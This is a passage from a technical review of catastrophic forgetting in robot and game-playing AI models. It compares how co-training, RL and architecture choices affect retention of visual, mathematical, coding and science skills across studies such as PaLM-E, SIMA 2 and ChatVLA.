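The largest loss is 1.5 points. The gain on RealWorldQA is within noise, since that test has only about 765 questions and each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. These results cover charts, diagrams and text in photographs, which a model doesn't learn about from robot recordings, so the general data in the mixture is probably why the losses were small.

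The co-trained model also performed much better when the scene changed. Fan and colleagues tested policies trained in clean scenes on randomly changed scenes in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. The co-trained model succeeded in 69.4% of attempts and the action-only model in 10.7%. The comparison includes no clean-scene score for the action-only model, so the gap could reflect weaker control in general as well as weaker robustness.

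*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) supports Fan and colleagues. Its developers started from Qwen3-VL-4B, one of the two models that Yu and colleagues used, and pre-trained it jointly on robot data and image-and-text data. The resulting VLM scores slightly below the original on most general tests, but slightly above it on ERQA, the embodied-reasoning test, at 40.8%. The developers suggest that general examples made from robot recordings improved its perception of robot scenes, though a gain this small on a 400-question test could equally be chance.

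A third outcome lies between collapse and near-complete retention. *InternVLA-M1* (2025) compares three ways of training a robot model built from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The action-only version has no general scores. Plain co-training mixed the robot data with examples of spatial grounding, or locating things in an image. The full method also trained the vision-language model on spatial and general questions beforehand and added a spatial prompt to the robot instructions.

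| Test | Plain co-training | InternVLA-M1 |
|---|---|---|
| MME (out of 2,800) | 1106 | 1411 |
| MMVet | 19.2 | 23.3 |
| TextVQA | 20.5 | 28.6 |
| POPE | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| RefCOCO-g | 47.1 | 71.2 |

Plain co-training kept the model answering questions, but its answers on MME were barely better than guesses. MME asks two yes-or-no questions about each image and scores each of its 14 categories as the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both answers correct. Random guessing would average 50 + 25 in each category, or 1,050 overall, and the co-trained model scored 1,106. It did better on POPE, scoring 78.0% where guessing gives about 50%.

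The comparison has no row for the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so retention can't be calculated. *StarVLA* describes the same experiment and reports that the full method retains about 70% of the original grounding performance. That can't be a true retention rate, because if the full method's RefCOCO-g score of 71.2% were 70% of the original score, the original would have scored above 100%. The 70% is probably the RefCOCO-g score itself.

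### Co-trained models that others can download

Hancock and colleagues also tested π0.5 and MolmoAct, two released robot models that had been co-trained. MolmoAct is a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. The table groups the scores by the type of answer each test requires.

| Test | Answer | MolmoAct | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | short text | 57.5 | 10.0 |
| DocVQA | short text | 58.7 | 4.6 |
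| ChartQA | short text | 55.9 | 5.1 |
| OCRBench | short text | 52.7 | 6.8 |
| InfoVQA | short text | 41.9 | 7.7 |
| MMBench, English | option letter | 55.1 | 6.8 |
| MMBench, Chinese | option letter | 46.3 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | mostly option letter | 28.4 | 24.0 |
| AI2D | option letter | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| MMStar | option letter | 1.2 | 21.7 |
| RealWorldQA | mixed | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| MME (out of 2,800) | yes or no | 1224.5 | 1061.9 |

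MolmoAct retains a good deal of visual understanding. It averages about 53% on the five tests that ask for short text, all of which involve reading words or numbers in images. But it scores 2.0% on AI2D and 1.2% on MMStar, where blind guessing would give about 25%. Since the model can still read documents, it probably hasn't lost all ability to understand science diagrams, and more likely answers in a form that the scoring program rejects. MolmoAct does well on MMBench, which also uses option letters, so the difference may lie in how each program extracts the answer from a reply. The mixed-in data could also have contributed if it gave the model plenty of practice at short answers and little at choosing letters.

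π0.5 has almost the reverse pattern. Its scores on MMMU, AI2D and MMStar are all close to 25%, and its MME score is 12 points above the coin-tosser's 1,050. It apparently still replies with letters and with yes or no, but its choices are about as good as random ones. On the five short-text tests, where guessing earns almost nothing, it averages 7%. Hancock and colleagues conclude that co-training doesn't guarantee retention. *VLA-GSE* likewise places π0.5 far below strong general VLMs.

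Hancock and colleagues give no scores for the VLMs that π0.5 and MolmoAct started from. MolmoAct beats Prismatic on all five short-text tests, but Prismatic isn't its original model, so this doesn't show that robot training improved its reading. Aissi and colleagues' comparison of π0.5 with PaliGemma, its starting model, confirms the loss, although testing π0.5 with a single picture may exaggerate it.

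MME scores deserve less weight than the other test scores in these comparisons. Gemma 3 12B, the VLM that Hancock and colleagues used for their robot model, beats Prismatic on the eleven other tests but scores 1182.3 on MME, against Prismatic's 1456.6. MME probably measures reply format as much as understanding, since a much stronger model scores so low on it.

### What could explain the difference

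The recipes differ in several ways at once. Four of them are precise enough to set side by side.

| Model | Original VLM | General data | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' co-trained model | Qwen2.5-VL-3B or Qwen3-VL-4B | VQA | as much as robot data | steep decline |
| *InternVLA-M1*, plain co-training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | locating objects | 64 examples to 256 robot examples, λ = 1 | partial, with MME near chance |
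| Guo and colleagues' nanoAstra | Qwen3.5-9B | broad mixture of 1.55 million examples | 37.3% of predicted tokens | 87% to 99% retained |
| Fan and colleagues' NEO-VLA | their own 2-billion-parameter VLM | broad mixture | every second step, λ = 0.1 | 98% to 102% retained |

Some VLMs might be more fragile than others, but this can't account for the whole disagreement. Yu and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-4B, as did Xiaomi-Robotics-0, yet one co-trained model collapsed while the other stayed close to the original. Size doesn't explain the disagreement either, since the smallest VLM in the table retained the most.

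A larger share of general data does not appear to be the main protection, since Yu and colleagues' 1:1 mixture did not do best. Fan and colleagues used general data on every second step at a weight of 0.1, which gave it on average a twentieth of the action loss's nominal weight. *Qwen-VLA* uses similarly small amounts. General image-and-text data makes up 3.4% of its pre-training tokens, and all image-and-text data together makes up 8.5%. These numbers are only a rough guide to how strongly general data affects training, because the two losses have different units and a loss with a weight of 0.1 can still have a large effect if its gradient is large. None of these experiments varied the share of general data while holding everything else fixed.

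Fan and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the VLM's weights. Yu and colleagues used 1 × 10⁻⁵ for their main robot model but give no rate for their forgetting study. If they also used 1 × 10⁻⁵ there, the training with the lower rate did more harm, which is the opposite of what might be expected.

Heavier exposure to robot data did not ruin NEO-VLA either. One of its full-model stages trained on about 614 million examples (75,000 steps of 8,192), while Yu and colleagues' main model trained on about 10 million (40,000 steps of 256). Larger batches make each step less noisy, which may help avoid accidental damage. A long run also leaves more time to recover from an early dip, as in the two-weight example and in nanoAstra's scores.

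Fan and colleagues first froze the VLM and trained only the action expert and its input modules for 113,400 steps, so the expert was already competent when its gradients began to reach the VLM. This may have reduced the damage, but it probably wasn't enough by itself, because the action-only model seems likely to have started from the same point and still lost the ability to write text.

The breadth of the general data is the explanation that best fits the outcomes. Fan and colleagues describe their data as a diverse mixture, and Guo and colleagues used a wide range of general examples. Plain co-training in *InternVLA-M1* used only object-locating examples, and the model did poorly at reading text. Yu and colleagues describe their general data only as visual question answering, which could be broad or narrow. Even the 3.4% share in *Qwen-VLA* combines captions, knowledge questions, text reading,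 instruction-following and object-locating. But no experiment here compares the same model trained on narrow and broad mixtures of equal size, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

**A later stage on robot data alone.** A developer may co-train a model and then tune it on recordings from one particular robot. If this last stage leaves out general data, it is action-only training, and *StarVLA* reports that 20,000 steps of such training reduced a model's ability to locate objects to a nearly random level. Final tuning is commonly about that long. InternVLA-M1's real-robot models, for example, were tuned for 20,000 steps. Tuning without general data might explain poor scores in a released model, but it can't explain Yu and colleagues' result, because their scores fell while the general data was still in the mixture.

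Developers handle the final training stages differently. Fan and colleagues kept the co-training settings when they trained on their own robot data for another 75,000 steps. Qwen-VLA's supervised stage also includes image questions, with λ = 0.1, but its last stage is RL that rewards only task completion. That stage uses a very low learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which should limit the damage. Xiaomi-Robotics-0's developers tested their VLM after pre-training, so their scores don't reflect any tuning users do later.

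Two of the comparisons isolate a single factor. Fan and colleagues changed only whether general data was present. Retention was near-complete with it, and the model produced no usable text without it. One run each is enough to establish an effect that large. The experiment behind *InternVLA-M1* isolates the spatial prompt. *StarVLA* reports an intermediate version with the prompt but without the extra VLM training beforehand, and the prompt alone raised the MME score from 1106 to 1374, RefCOCO-g from 47.1% to 68.1%, and TextVQA from 20.5% to 28.4%.

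The gain on TextVQA is surprising, because a prompt about where things are does not train reading. One possible reason is that the prompt makes the robot examples more like the general ones, so that learning to act disturbs the VLM less. InternVLA-M1 measured how much the main gradient directions of the action and object-locating losses overlap, with a higher score meaning more overlap. Plain co-training scored 0.25 and the spatially guided version scored 0.42. If this explanation is right, retention depends on the form of the robot data as well as the choice of general data, which would help explain why two mixtures with the same ratio can give very different results.

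To test the remaining explanations directly, researchers could start from Yu and colleagues' setup, which fails, and change one ingredient at a time: the general dataset, then the weight, then the learning rate and the number of steps. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that co-training can preserve nearly all of a VLM's visual understanding, but adding some general data in some proportion often isn't enough.

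### What co-training costs

The most obvious drawback of mixing in general data is extra computation, though the increase for a single run is modest. At every step, *StarVLA*'s toolkit runs separate forward and backward passes for a robot batch and a general batch. InternVLA-M1 uses 64 general examples for every 256 robot examples, which adds a quarter to the number of examples. Fan and colleagues reduce the extra computation by including general data only on every second step.

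Finding a good mixing ratio takes more work. Hancock and colleagues object that tuning it requires many training runs, each of which the developer has to check on both VQA and a physical robot. *StarVLA* reports that 100,000 steps of robot training with 128 examples per step took about 49 hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. At that speed, trying five ratios would take about ten days, even without the general batches. Hancock and colleagues ran 210 physical trials per model in their own robot evaluation, so testing five ratios as thoroughly would take 1,050.

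The general data also takes work to prepare. For its driving questions alone, *Qwen-VLA* combines more than a dozen datasets, rewrites multiple-choice questions as free-form ones, and converts every bounding box to a common scale. Its detailed descriptions of robot movements went through two rounds of automatic annotation, then human correction, and these 48,000 examples make up 0.2% of the pre-training mixture. A team that starts from another company's VLM usually can't access its training data, so the team has to guess which examples will exercise the abilities it wants to keep.

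Co-training doesn't appear to reduce robot performance in these experiments. In *InternVLA-M1*, plain co-training raised success on simulated tasks with one robot arm from 54.7% to 61.1%, and Fan and colleagues' co-trained model did far better than their action-only one. Hancock and colleagues point out, however, that co-training only counteracts the effects of the mismatch between robot data and the VLM's original data, and doesn't remove the mismatch itself. A developer who later teaches the same model a new robot or new tasks will therefore probably have to mix in general data again.

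## Do language, mathematics, coding and science skills survive?

Nearly all the retention scores so far come from questions about images, which don't show whether a robot model can still write a program or solve an algebra problem. Few developers test text abilities such as these, and their results range from near-total loss to no measurable loss.

### PaLM-E and the size of the model

The oldest of these comparisons is Google's *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which attached an image encoder to each of three sizes of PaLM, a text-only language model, and trained the combined models on a mixture of data. Images with captions or questions made up about 90% of the mixture, robot data 8.9% and plain text from Wikipedia 0.5%. PaLM-E writes short steps such as "find a sponge", and separate controllers turn them into movements.

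The team then gave 21 language tests to each PaLM-E model and to the PaLM model it started from. Four measure generation by having the model write the answer itself. Three of those ask factual questions, and the fourth, Lambada, asks for the last word of a passage. The other 17 measure understanding, mostly by having the model choose among given answers.

| PaLM-E | Original PaLM | Generation | Change | Understanding | Change |
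|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 8 billion | 32.4 → 4.1 | −87.3% | 64.7 → 55.0 | −15.0% |
| 84 billion | 62 billion | 47.8 → 18.4 | −61.6% | 72.3 → 69.2 | −4.3% |
| 562 billion | 540 billion | 53.8 → 51.7 | −3.8% | 78.2 → 78.5 | +0.4% |

(The paper's text gives the last generation loss as 3.9%, which is what the rounded averages yield.)

The smallest model's understanding looks worse after correction for chance. Its score on HellaSwag, which offers four possible endings for a short description, fell from 68.2% to 48.4%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept only 54% of its original advantage over guessing.

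The middle model lost most of its generation score but little of its understanding. On StoryCloze, where it has to pick the right ending for a short story, it scored 83.9%, compared with 83.8% for the original. On Lambada, where it has to supply the ending, it fell from 75.5% to 26.1%. Much of its knowledge of language probably survived, but the way it writes changed. Training mostly on captions and short answers may well have made it write more like a caption.

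Among these three models, the larger ones forgot less, plausibly because a larger network has more spare weights and can learn the new task with smaller changes to those the old tasks need. But Driess and colleagues report only one model per size, and the smallest also had a smaller image encoder (4 billion parameters against 22 billion). Fan and colleagues' small co-trained model showed that a small model can also keep its skills, at least visual ones. Even the largest PaLM-E lost some factual recall. Its score on TriviaQA, a trivia test, fell from 81.4% to 74.6%, while a small gain on Lambada kept the average up.

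The results can't show how much of the decline came from robot data. The robot examples were under a tenth of the mixture, and their target outputs were English sentences, which are much closer to PaLM's original training text than key presses or action tokens. The captions could have caused most of the decline. Driess and colleagues would have needed an otherwise identical model trained on the same captions without robot data to find out. They did train versions with the language model frozen, which keep all of PaLM's scores because its weights don't change, but these versions sometimes did worse on robot tasks. None of the 21 tests covers coding or competition mathematics.

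### How SIMA 2 learned to play

SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's game-playing agent, is a better test case because its outputs are actions. The SIMA Team started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini, and trained it in three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim. Given video frames and an instruction, the model writes structured text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements.

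Human gameplay makes up most of the training data. In some sessions, one person played freely and described the actions afterwards. In others, one person gave live instructions and a second person carried them out, so each instruction came before the action it caused. Players don't write down their reasoning, so the team took a fairly small number of good recordings and had Gemini Pro, a larger model, add internal reasoning and dialogue that matched what the player saw and did. The team calls this "bridge" data because it connects language to actions. The rest of the mixture is ordinary Gemini pretraining data without gameplay.

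After SFT on this mixture, RL rewarded the agent for completing tasks in the game or correctly answering questions about the scene, both of which a program could check.

The SIMA Team describes the mixture as crucial for keeping the original model's abilities, which agrees with the co-training results for robot models. But the team publishes no run without the pretraining data and doesn't say how much of the mixture that data made up. SIMA 2 therefore adds no direct evidence that co-training works.

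Gameplay training greatly improved control. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically scored game tasks and Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to human players.

The SIMA Team concluded that competent embodied interaction doesn't emerge from pretraining on language and images alone. Less than a year later, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contradicted this for robot arms in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*. They had two of OpenAI's general-purpose models control the simulated arm in LIBERO by writing the next gripper position as text. At the models' longest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra completed 80.6% of the tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol 76.2%. Models that reason at length before each move might still fail at game tasks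 with a time limit of a few seconds.

### What SIMA 2 lost

The SIMA Team compared SIMA 2 with the baseline Gemini model on three text-only tests. One is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a selective contest for US high-school students. *Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation* (2026), which uses AIME to check whether a merged search agent can still reason, describes the 2025 edition as 30 problems in algebra, combinatorics, number theory and geometry. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

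LiveCodeBench labels its programming problems by release date, so researchers can restrict the test to problems that a model is unlikely to have seen in training. The model writes a program, which must pass a set of test cases. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, which specialists wrote so that a search engine would be of little help. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

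| Test | Ability | Change after SFT | Change after SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | coding | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME | mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These are relative changes. For example, a model that originally solved 20 AIME problems would solve about 15 after SFT and about 17 after RL. The SIMA Team publishes no absolute scores, error bars or test sizes, and doesn't name the version of Flash-Lite.

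The missing absolute scores matter most for GPQA, because random guessing would score about 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a relative loss of 19.5% leaves 48.3%, which is 67% of the original advantage over guessing. If it scored 40%, the same relative loss leaves 48% of that advantage.

It's also unclear whether the baseline is the checkpoint that training started from. The SIMA Team started from a "pretrained" Flash-Lite checkpoint and compared the result with a Gemini model that had no SIMA training. If that model had received general training that the starting checkpoint lacked, part of the gap would be unrelated to game training.

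### Which of the losses could be chance

Whether these losses are larger than chance would explain depends on the original scores and the number of questions, so the table below assumes values for both. It gives each loss in standard errors for original scores between 40% and 80%, treating the two models' results as independent.

| Test | Assumed questions | Loss after SFT | Loss after SFT and RL |
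|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 400 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 1.0 to 2.3 |
| AIME | 30 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 1.3 to 3.0 | 1.6 to 3.5 |

The SIMA Team's largest loss, 25.5% in mathematics, is among the least certain of its results because AIME has so few problems. The recovery from −25.5% to −15.4% during RL is even less certain. If the original score were 60%, the recovery would amount to about two problems out of 30. The GPQA loss is the most likely of the three to be real.

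These estimates are probably too cautious. The AIME result can't come from a single pass over 30 problems, since no model with 30 or fewer correct answers can lose exactly 25.5% of them. The SIMA Team must have averaged several attempts at each problem or used more than one year's exam, and either choice reduces the noise. In Miller's example of repeated sampling, averaging could shrink the standard error by a factor of at most 1.7, which would put the AIME loss after SFT between 1.4 and 3.1 standard errors. A paired comparison of the two models would probably reduce the error further.

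If the original model scored 60% on every test, the three losses combined come to 2.2 standard errors after SFT and 2.6 after RL. So SIMA 2 very probably lost some general ability, although it's hard to be sure that any one skill declined.

### Is the loss modest?

The SIMA Team calls the result "a minor regression", which is reasonable for coding but hard to justify for a model that may have lost a quarter of its mathematics score after SFT and a fifth of its science score after RL. The team's conclusion that the agent can act fluently "without sacrificing the reasoning capabilities of its foundation" is too strong, since all six changes are losses.

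There is still a good case for the team's optimism. Action-only robot models such as OpenVLA scored zero on most general tests, while SIMA 2 kept between 80% and 92% of its scores after RL. In exchange for the loss, it went from failing almost every game task to playing nearly as well as people do. Competition mathematics matters little to a player who wants help building a shelter in Valheim, and SIMA 2 kept language skills that do matter in a game, such as following instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay data was in English.

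The agent also doesn't have to do all its own reasoning. In one experiment, Gemini Pro received the recent video and sent instructions to SIMA 2, which carried them out. Together they built a campfire by following a diagram. With this arrangement, some loss of reasoning ability in SIMA 2 matters less, because a larger model that never trained on gameplay can do the reasoning.

But even if this makes the trade worthwhile, SIMA 2 still gave up some general ability for better control. On a plot of the two, SIMA 2 and the original Flash-Lite are both on the Pareto frontier, because each beats the other on one measure.

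Part of the loss might come from a change in how the agent reasons rather than from lost knowledge. SIMA 2 has to respond quickly, and its training examples pair short thoughts with actions. If it also kept its reasoning short on AIME, it would stop working on problems too early. But coding also rewards long reasoning, and it declined least, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The SIMA Team also reports no general scores for training after the main RL stage, when the agent practised in ASKA, a survival game absent from its earlier training, on tasks that Gemini proposed and scored. The effect of this further practice on mathematics or coding is therefore unknown.

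### A robot brain that matches its sibling

Two reports from 2026 give general scores for later robot models. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter language model that makes a robot's high-level decisions. It works entirely in text, choosing actions such as moving to a zone of a simulated supermarket or picking an item from a shelf. Its developers started from Qwen3-8B-Base and first trained it on general problems, using SFT and then RL. They then trained a specialist on the supermarket and a simulated museum, and finally merged the weights of several specialists.

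The merging method, TIES, calculates how each specialist's weights differ from those of their shared starting model and discards the small changes. Where a weight increased in some specialists and decreased in others, it keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total. The developers then blended in a little of another general model.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Athena, before specialist training | Athena-Brain-8B |
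|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.8 | 73.8 | 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 68.8 | 64.6 | 70.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 53.1 | 48.9 | 54.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.6 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 85.6 | 74.0 | 76.7 |

The finished model scores about the same as Qwen3-8B, the standard model built from the same base, on mathematics, coding and science. The two-point gap on GPQA amounts to four questions out of 198. Embodied training can't have caused the larger nine-point gap in logic puzzles, because that gap existed before the developers trained any specialists.

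The comparison shows that a developer can finish with a robot model whose general scores match those of an ordinary model of the same size. It isn't a before-and-after measurement, because Qwen3-8B is a sibling of Athena-Brain-8B, not its starting point. It also doesn't show what the embodied stage alone did, since Li and colleagues don't report a full set of general scores for the embodied specialist. Between the middle and right-hand columns, the developers also added general RL, the merging step and the outside model, any of which could have made up for damage from the museum and supermarket training.

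The same report gives scores for two other robot-oriented models. MiMo-Embodied-7B got 62.1% on AIME 2024 and 51.0% on GPQA Diamond. RynnBrain-8B got 2.9% on AIME 2024 but 40.9% on GPQA Diamond, more than four standard errors above guessing. Embodied training may not have caused RynnBrain-8B's low score on AIME's competition problems, because the model it started from might never have learned to reason at length. Without the original models' scores, these results don't measure retention.

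Developers can also check whether a robot model still behaves safely in conversation. Google DeepMind (2026) reports in its July model card that Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for reasoning about physical scenes, complies with Gemini's content safety policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash. This comparison concerns harmful content, so a model could do well on it even after losing much of its mathematical ability.

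### A model that lost nothing measurable

The cleanest before-and-after comparison is Tang and colleagues' experiment, published in November 2026. They trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B to control robots using only RL, with no demonstrations or general data. At each turn, the model looks at the camera images, reasons in words, and writes the gripper's next position as text. A conventional controller then moves the arm. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

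Training only on LIBERO raised the model's success rate there from 1.6% to 74.4%. After further training on two tasks from RoboDojo, another simulator, the model completed 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot that it had not been trained on. The original model completed none.

Tang and colleagues then gave the final model and the original the same questions, averaged repeated answers on three of the tests, and calculated paired 95% intervals.

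| Test | Questions × answers each | Original | After RL | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 30 × 16 | 98.3 | 98.5 | −1.7 to +2.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 × 8 | 89.6 | 89.7 | −1.0 to +1.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 131 × 4 | 88.0 | 88.4 | −2.1 to +2.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 300 × 1 | 73.0 | 72.7 | −4.0 to +3.3 |

They also ran five tests with images. The largest change was a loss of 2.0 points on ERQA, the embodied-reasoning test, and this was also within the margin of error.

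These intervals are narrow enough to rule out losses like SIMA 2's. A relative loss of 19.5% on GPQA would have lowered this model's score by 17.5 points, but the interval allows a drop of only about one point. The AIME result is weaker evidence than it looks. The original model already solved almost every problem, so the test would only detect damage severe enough to make the model fail problems that were easy for it. A harder exam might still reveal a loss in mathematics.

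The model also learned less than SIMA 2 did in some respects. It chooses one gripper position at a time and leaves the movement to the controller. At the fastest speed Tang and colleagues measured, a turn takes about four seconds. On the full RoboDojo benchmark of 42 tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 540 attempts, and 15 of those successes came from the two tasks it had trained on. In more than two thirds of the attempts, it filled its context window, which limits how much text and how many images it can process. A model that had to learn fast, continuous control might have had to change more.

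### Imitation or trial and error

One possible reason the two experiments' results differ is that SIMA 2 learned mainly by imitation. SFT trains the model to reproduce what the human player did, however unlike its own outputs that is. RL trains the model on text it was already likely to write, so the weights probably need to change less. Tang and colleagues avoided SFT partly because they feared it would harm general abilities, and they cite earlier research in which RL on a new task eroded a model's other skills less than SFT did.

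SIMA 2's results are consistent with this explanation. The average loss over the three tests was 15.3% after SFT and 14.4% after RL, so it arose before the RL stage.

Other differences could matter as much. Tang and colleagues' model wrote an average of about 3,200 tokens of reasoning before each move, which may have helped it retain long-form reasoning even though the subject was robots. SIMA 2's bridge data also contains reasoning, but that data made up only a small part of the training. Tang and colleagues also used a very low learning rate, 10⁻⁶, for only 340 updates. Their model is probably much larger than Flash-Lite, whose size Google hasn't published, and PaLM-E suggests that larger models retain more of their general abilities.

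RL does not always preserve general abilities. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which does not involve robots, studies small language models trained on raw problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. SFT on this data lowered Qwen3-4B's average score by 16.5 points on general reasoning and 21.6 points on mathematics, and RL on the same data also severely reduced general reasoning. Narrow training can therefore hurt mathematics even when the data is text on a closely related subject, so SIMA 2's losses may not come from anything specific to key presses.

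Tang and colleagues didn't train an SFT version of their model, so their experiment can't separate the effect of RL from that of the low learning rate or the long reasoning. A direct test would be to train a second copy of Qwen3.8-27B to imitate the successful attempts from their RL run until it controlled the robot as well as the RL model, and then compare the two models on the same nine benchmarks.

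## Are the missing abilities erased or only out of reach?

A robot model that scores zero on chart questions may have lost the knowledge needed to read a chart, or the knowledge may still be in its weights but no longer lead to an answer. A little practice at answering questions might bring back knowledge that is still there, but a developer would have to reteach lost knowledge, usually without the original training data. A test score alone can't distinguish the two cases, because a reply in the wrong format scores zero whatever the weights contain. The 0.04% on POPE that Yu and colleagues recorded after robot-only training is therefore consistent with both.

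Recoverable forgetting is called spurious forgetting, a term Junhao Zheng and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper on language models. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues explained one way it can arise. They trained a small language model on invented biographies until it recalled every fact, then only on new people, whose answers all came from one region of the vocabulary. Recall of old facts with answers outside that region quickly collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined. The model never saw the old biographies again, so the facts that came back must have survived the collapse.

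Suppose a model scores four possible home towns for a person and answers with the highest: Lyon 5, Nice 2, Oslo 1 and Bergen 0. Training on new people who all live in Norway raises the scores of both Norwegian towns by 6. The model now wrongly answers Oslo, but Lyon still scores 3 more than Nice, and subtracting 6 from the Norwegian towns would restore the right answer. If training had instead moved Lyon and Nice to 3 each, no such correction would help, because the two would be tied. Palit and colleagues found both effects. A large shift shared by all the old facts appeared early and later shrank, while small changes specific to each fact built up and lasted.

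Action-only robot training resembles the setting that produced the collapse, since every target output is a movement. The resemblance is weaker for models with an action expert, whose movements don't come from the vocabulary, and Palit and colleagues didn't test robot models. But their experiment provides a useful standard of proof, which is that an ability must return without being taught again to count as out of reach rather than erased.

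### A small amount of ordinary data

In *ChatVLA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of spurious forgetting to robot models. They first trained a 2-billion-parameter model in three ways. With robot demonstrations alone, it scored zero on all six general tests and gave no coherent answers to questions. When the demonstrations came with template sentences that reason about the task, the model could answer some questions, although the sentences had little to do with the tests. The third version trained on one ordinary image-and-text pair for every three robot examples. It stayed closest to the original model, Qwen2-VL, but did much worse on five real robot tasks. In the InternVLA-M1 and NEO-VLA experiments, by contrast, co-training improved robot performance.

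Zhou and colleagues concluded that robot data had disturbed the link between images and text without erasing the knowledge. The experiment doesn't show that, because the template sentences were in the training mixture from the start and may have prevented a loss rather than reversed one. Such sentences also don't always help, since ECoT writes similar ones and still scored zero on most general tests.

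ChatVLA, the model they built next, trains in two phases. It first learns control from robot demonstrations with reasoning sentences. In the second phase, it continues the robot training and also trains on image-and-text pairs from LLaVA-1.5, a public collection of questions and descriptions, again with one pair for every three robot examples.

ChatVLA also has two feed-forward layers in each block of the language model, one for control and one for understanding. A feed-forward layer processes each token separately, while an attention layer lets a token draw information from other tokens. Both tasks share the same attention layers, and the system prompt selects which of the two feed-forward layers runs. During the first phase, only the control feed-forward layers are used.

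The table compares ChatVLA with Qwen2-VL and with DiffusionVLA, an earlier model that learned from robot data with reasoning sentences.

| Test | Qwen2-VL | DiffusionVLA | ChatVLA | ChatVLA's raw retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 41.1 | 17.2 | 37.4 | 91% |
| MMStar | 48.0 | 21.1 | 47.2 | 98% |
| MME (out of 2,800) | 1872 | 187 | 1435 | 77% |
| TextVQA | 79.7 | 7.5 | 71.2 | 89% |
| DocVQA | 88.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 94% |
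| AI2D | 74.7 | 43.1 | 67.6 | 90% |
| ChartQA | 73.5 | 17.2 | 59.9 | 81% |
| RealWorldQA | 62.9 | 25.2 | 57.0 | 91% |

ChatVLA kept most of its visual understanding, although its MME score overstates how much. Guessing earns about 1,050 points on MME, so the chance-corrected retention is 47%. ChatVLA also succeeded in 55 of 107 attempts at twelve bathroom, kitchen and tabletop robot tasks, compared with 20 for OpenVLA.

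In the same comparison, OpenVLA scored zero on MMMU, whereas Hancock and colleagues reported 26.3%. Zhou and colleagues used a different evaluation package, so the gap supports the suspicion that the 26.3% came from the scoring program picking answers at random.

Some of ChatVLA's results do suggest that knowledge survived. The LLaVA-1.5 pairs come mostly from collections of everyday photographs and images of printed text. They can't have taught the model much about the 30 college subjects in MMMU, yet it kept 91% of its MMMU score. The number of pairs also made little difference. Going from one image-and-text pair per three robot examples to three pairs per robot example changed MMMU from 37.4% to 35.3% and ChartQA from 59.9% to 63.2%. If the second phase had been teaching these abilities from scratch, nine times as many pairs per robot example should have made a larger difference.

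But the knowledge may have survived in layers that robot training didn't change. The understanding layers were inactive during the first phase. If they began as copies of Qwen2-VL's feed-forward layers, as the design suggests, they still had their original weights when the second phase started, and only the shared attention layers had changed. Research on how language models recall facts, including a 2021 paper by Mor Geva and colleagues, locates much of that knowledge in feed-forward layers. ChatVLA therefore shows that a model can learn control while a protected part of it keeps its knowledge. To show that weights trained on robot data still contain that knowledge, Zhou and colleagues would have had to run the second phase on the robot-only model that scored zero.

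ChatVLA attributes its remaining gap on MMMU to missing data. The model trails Qwen2-VL mainly in art theory, laboratory medicine, pharmacy, literature and psychology, which the LLaVA-1.5 training data doesn't cover. That explanation fits poorly with spurious forgetting, because a model shouldn't need training data on the same subjects to recover knowledge that is only out of reach. However, the pattern could easily be noise. MMMU's validation split has only 30 questions per subject, and the overall gap of 3.7 points is about 1.6 standard errors.

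The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* covers ChatVLA and reports no study with matched training budgets that restores abilities lost in robot training. Without such a study, it's unclear how much less training it takes to recover these abilities than to learn them from scratch.

### Looking inside OpenVLA

If a model can't answer in words, researchers can examine its internal activity instead, as *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) does for OpenVLA.

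They began with attention maps, which show how strongly the model draws on each patch of an image as it processes the text. For a question about whether a plate is visible, the map from the VLM Qwen2.5-VL concentrated on the plate, while the map from an OpenVLA with further robot fine-tuning spread over the background and other objects. However, they show no attention maps for Prismatic, the model OpenVLA started from, so OpenVLA may have inherited its diffuse attention.

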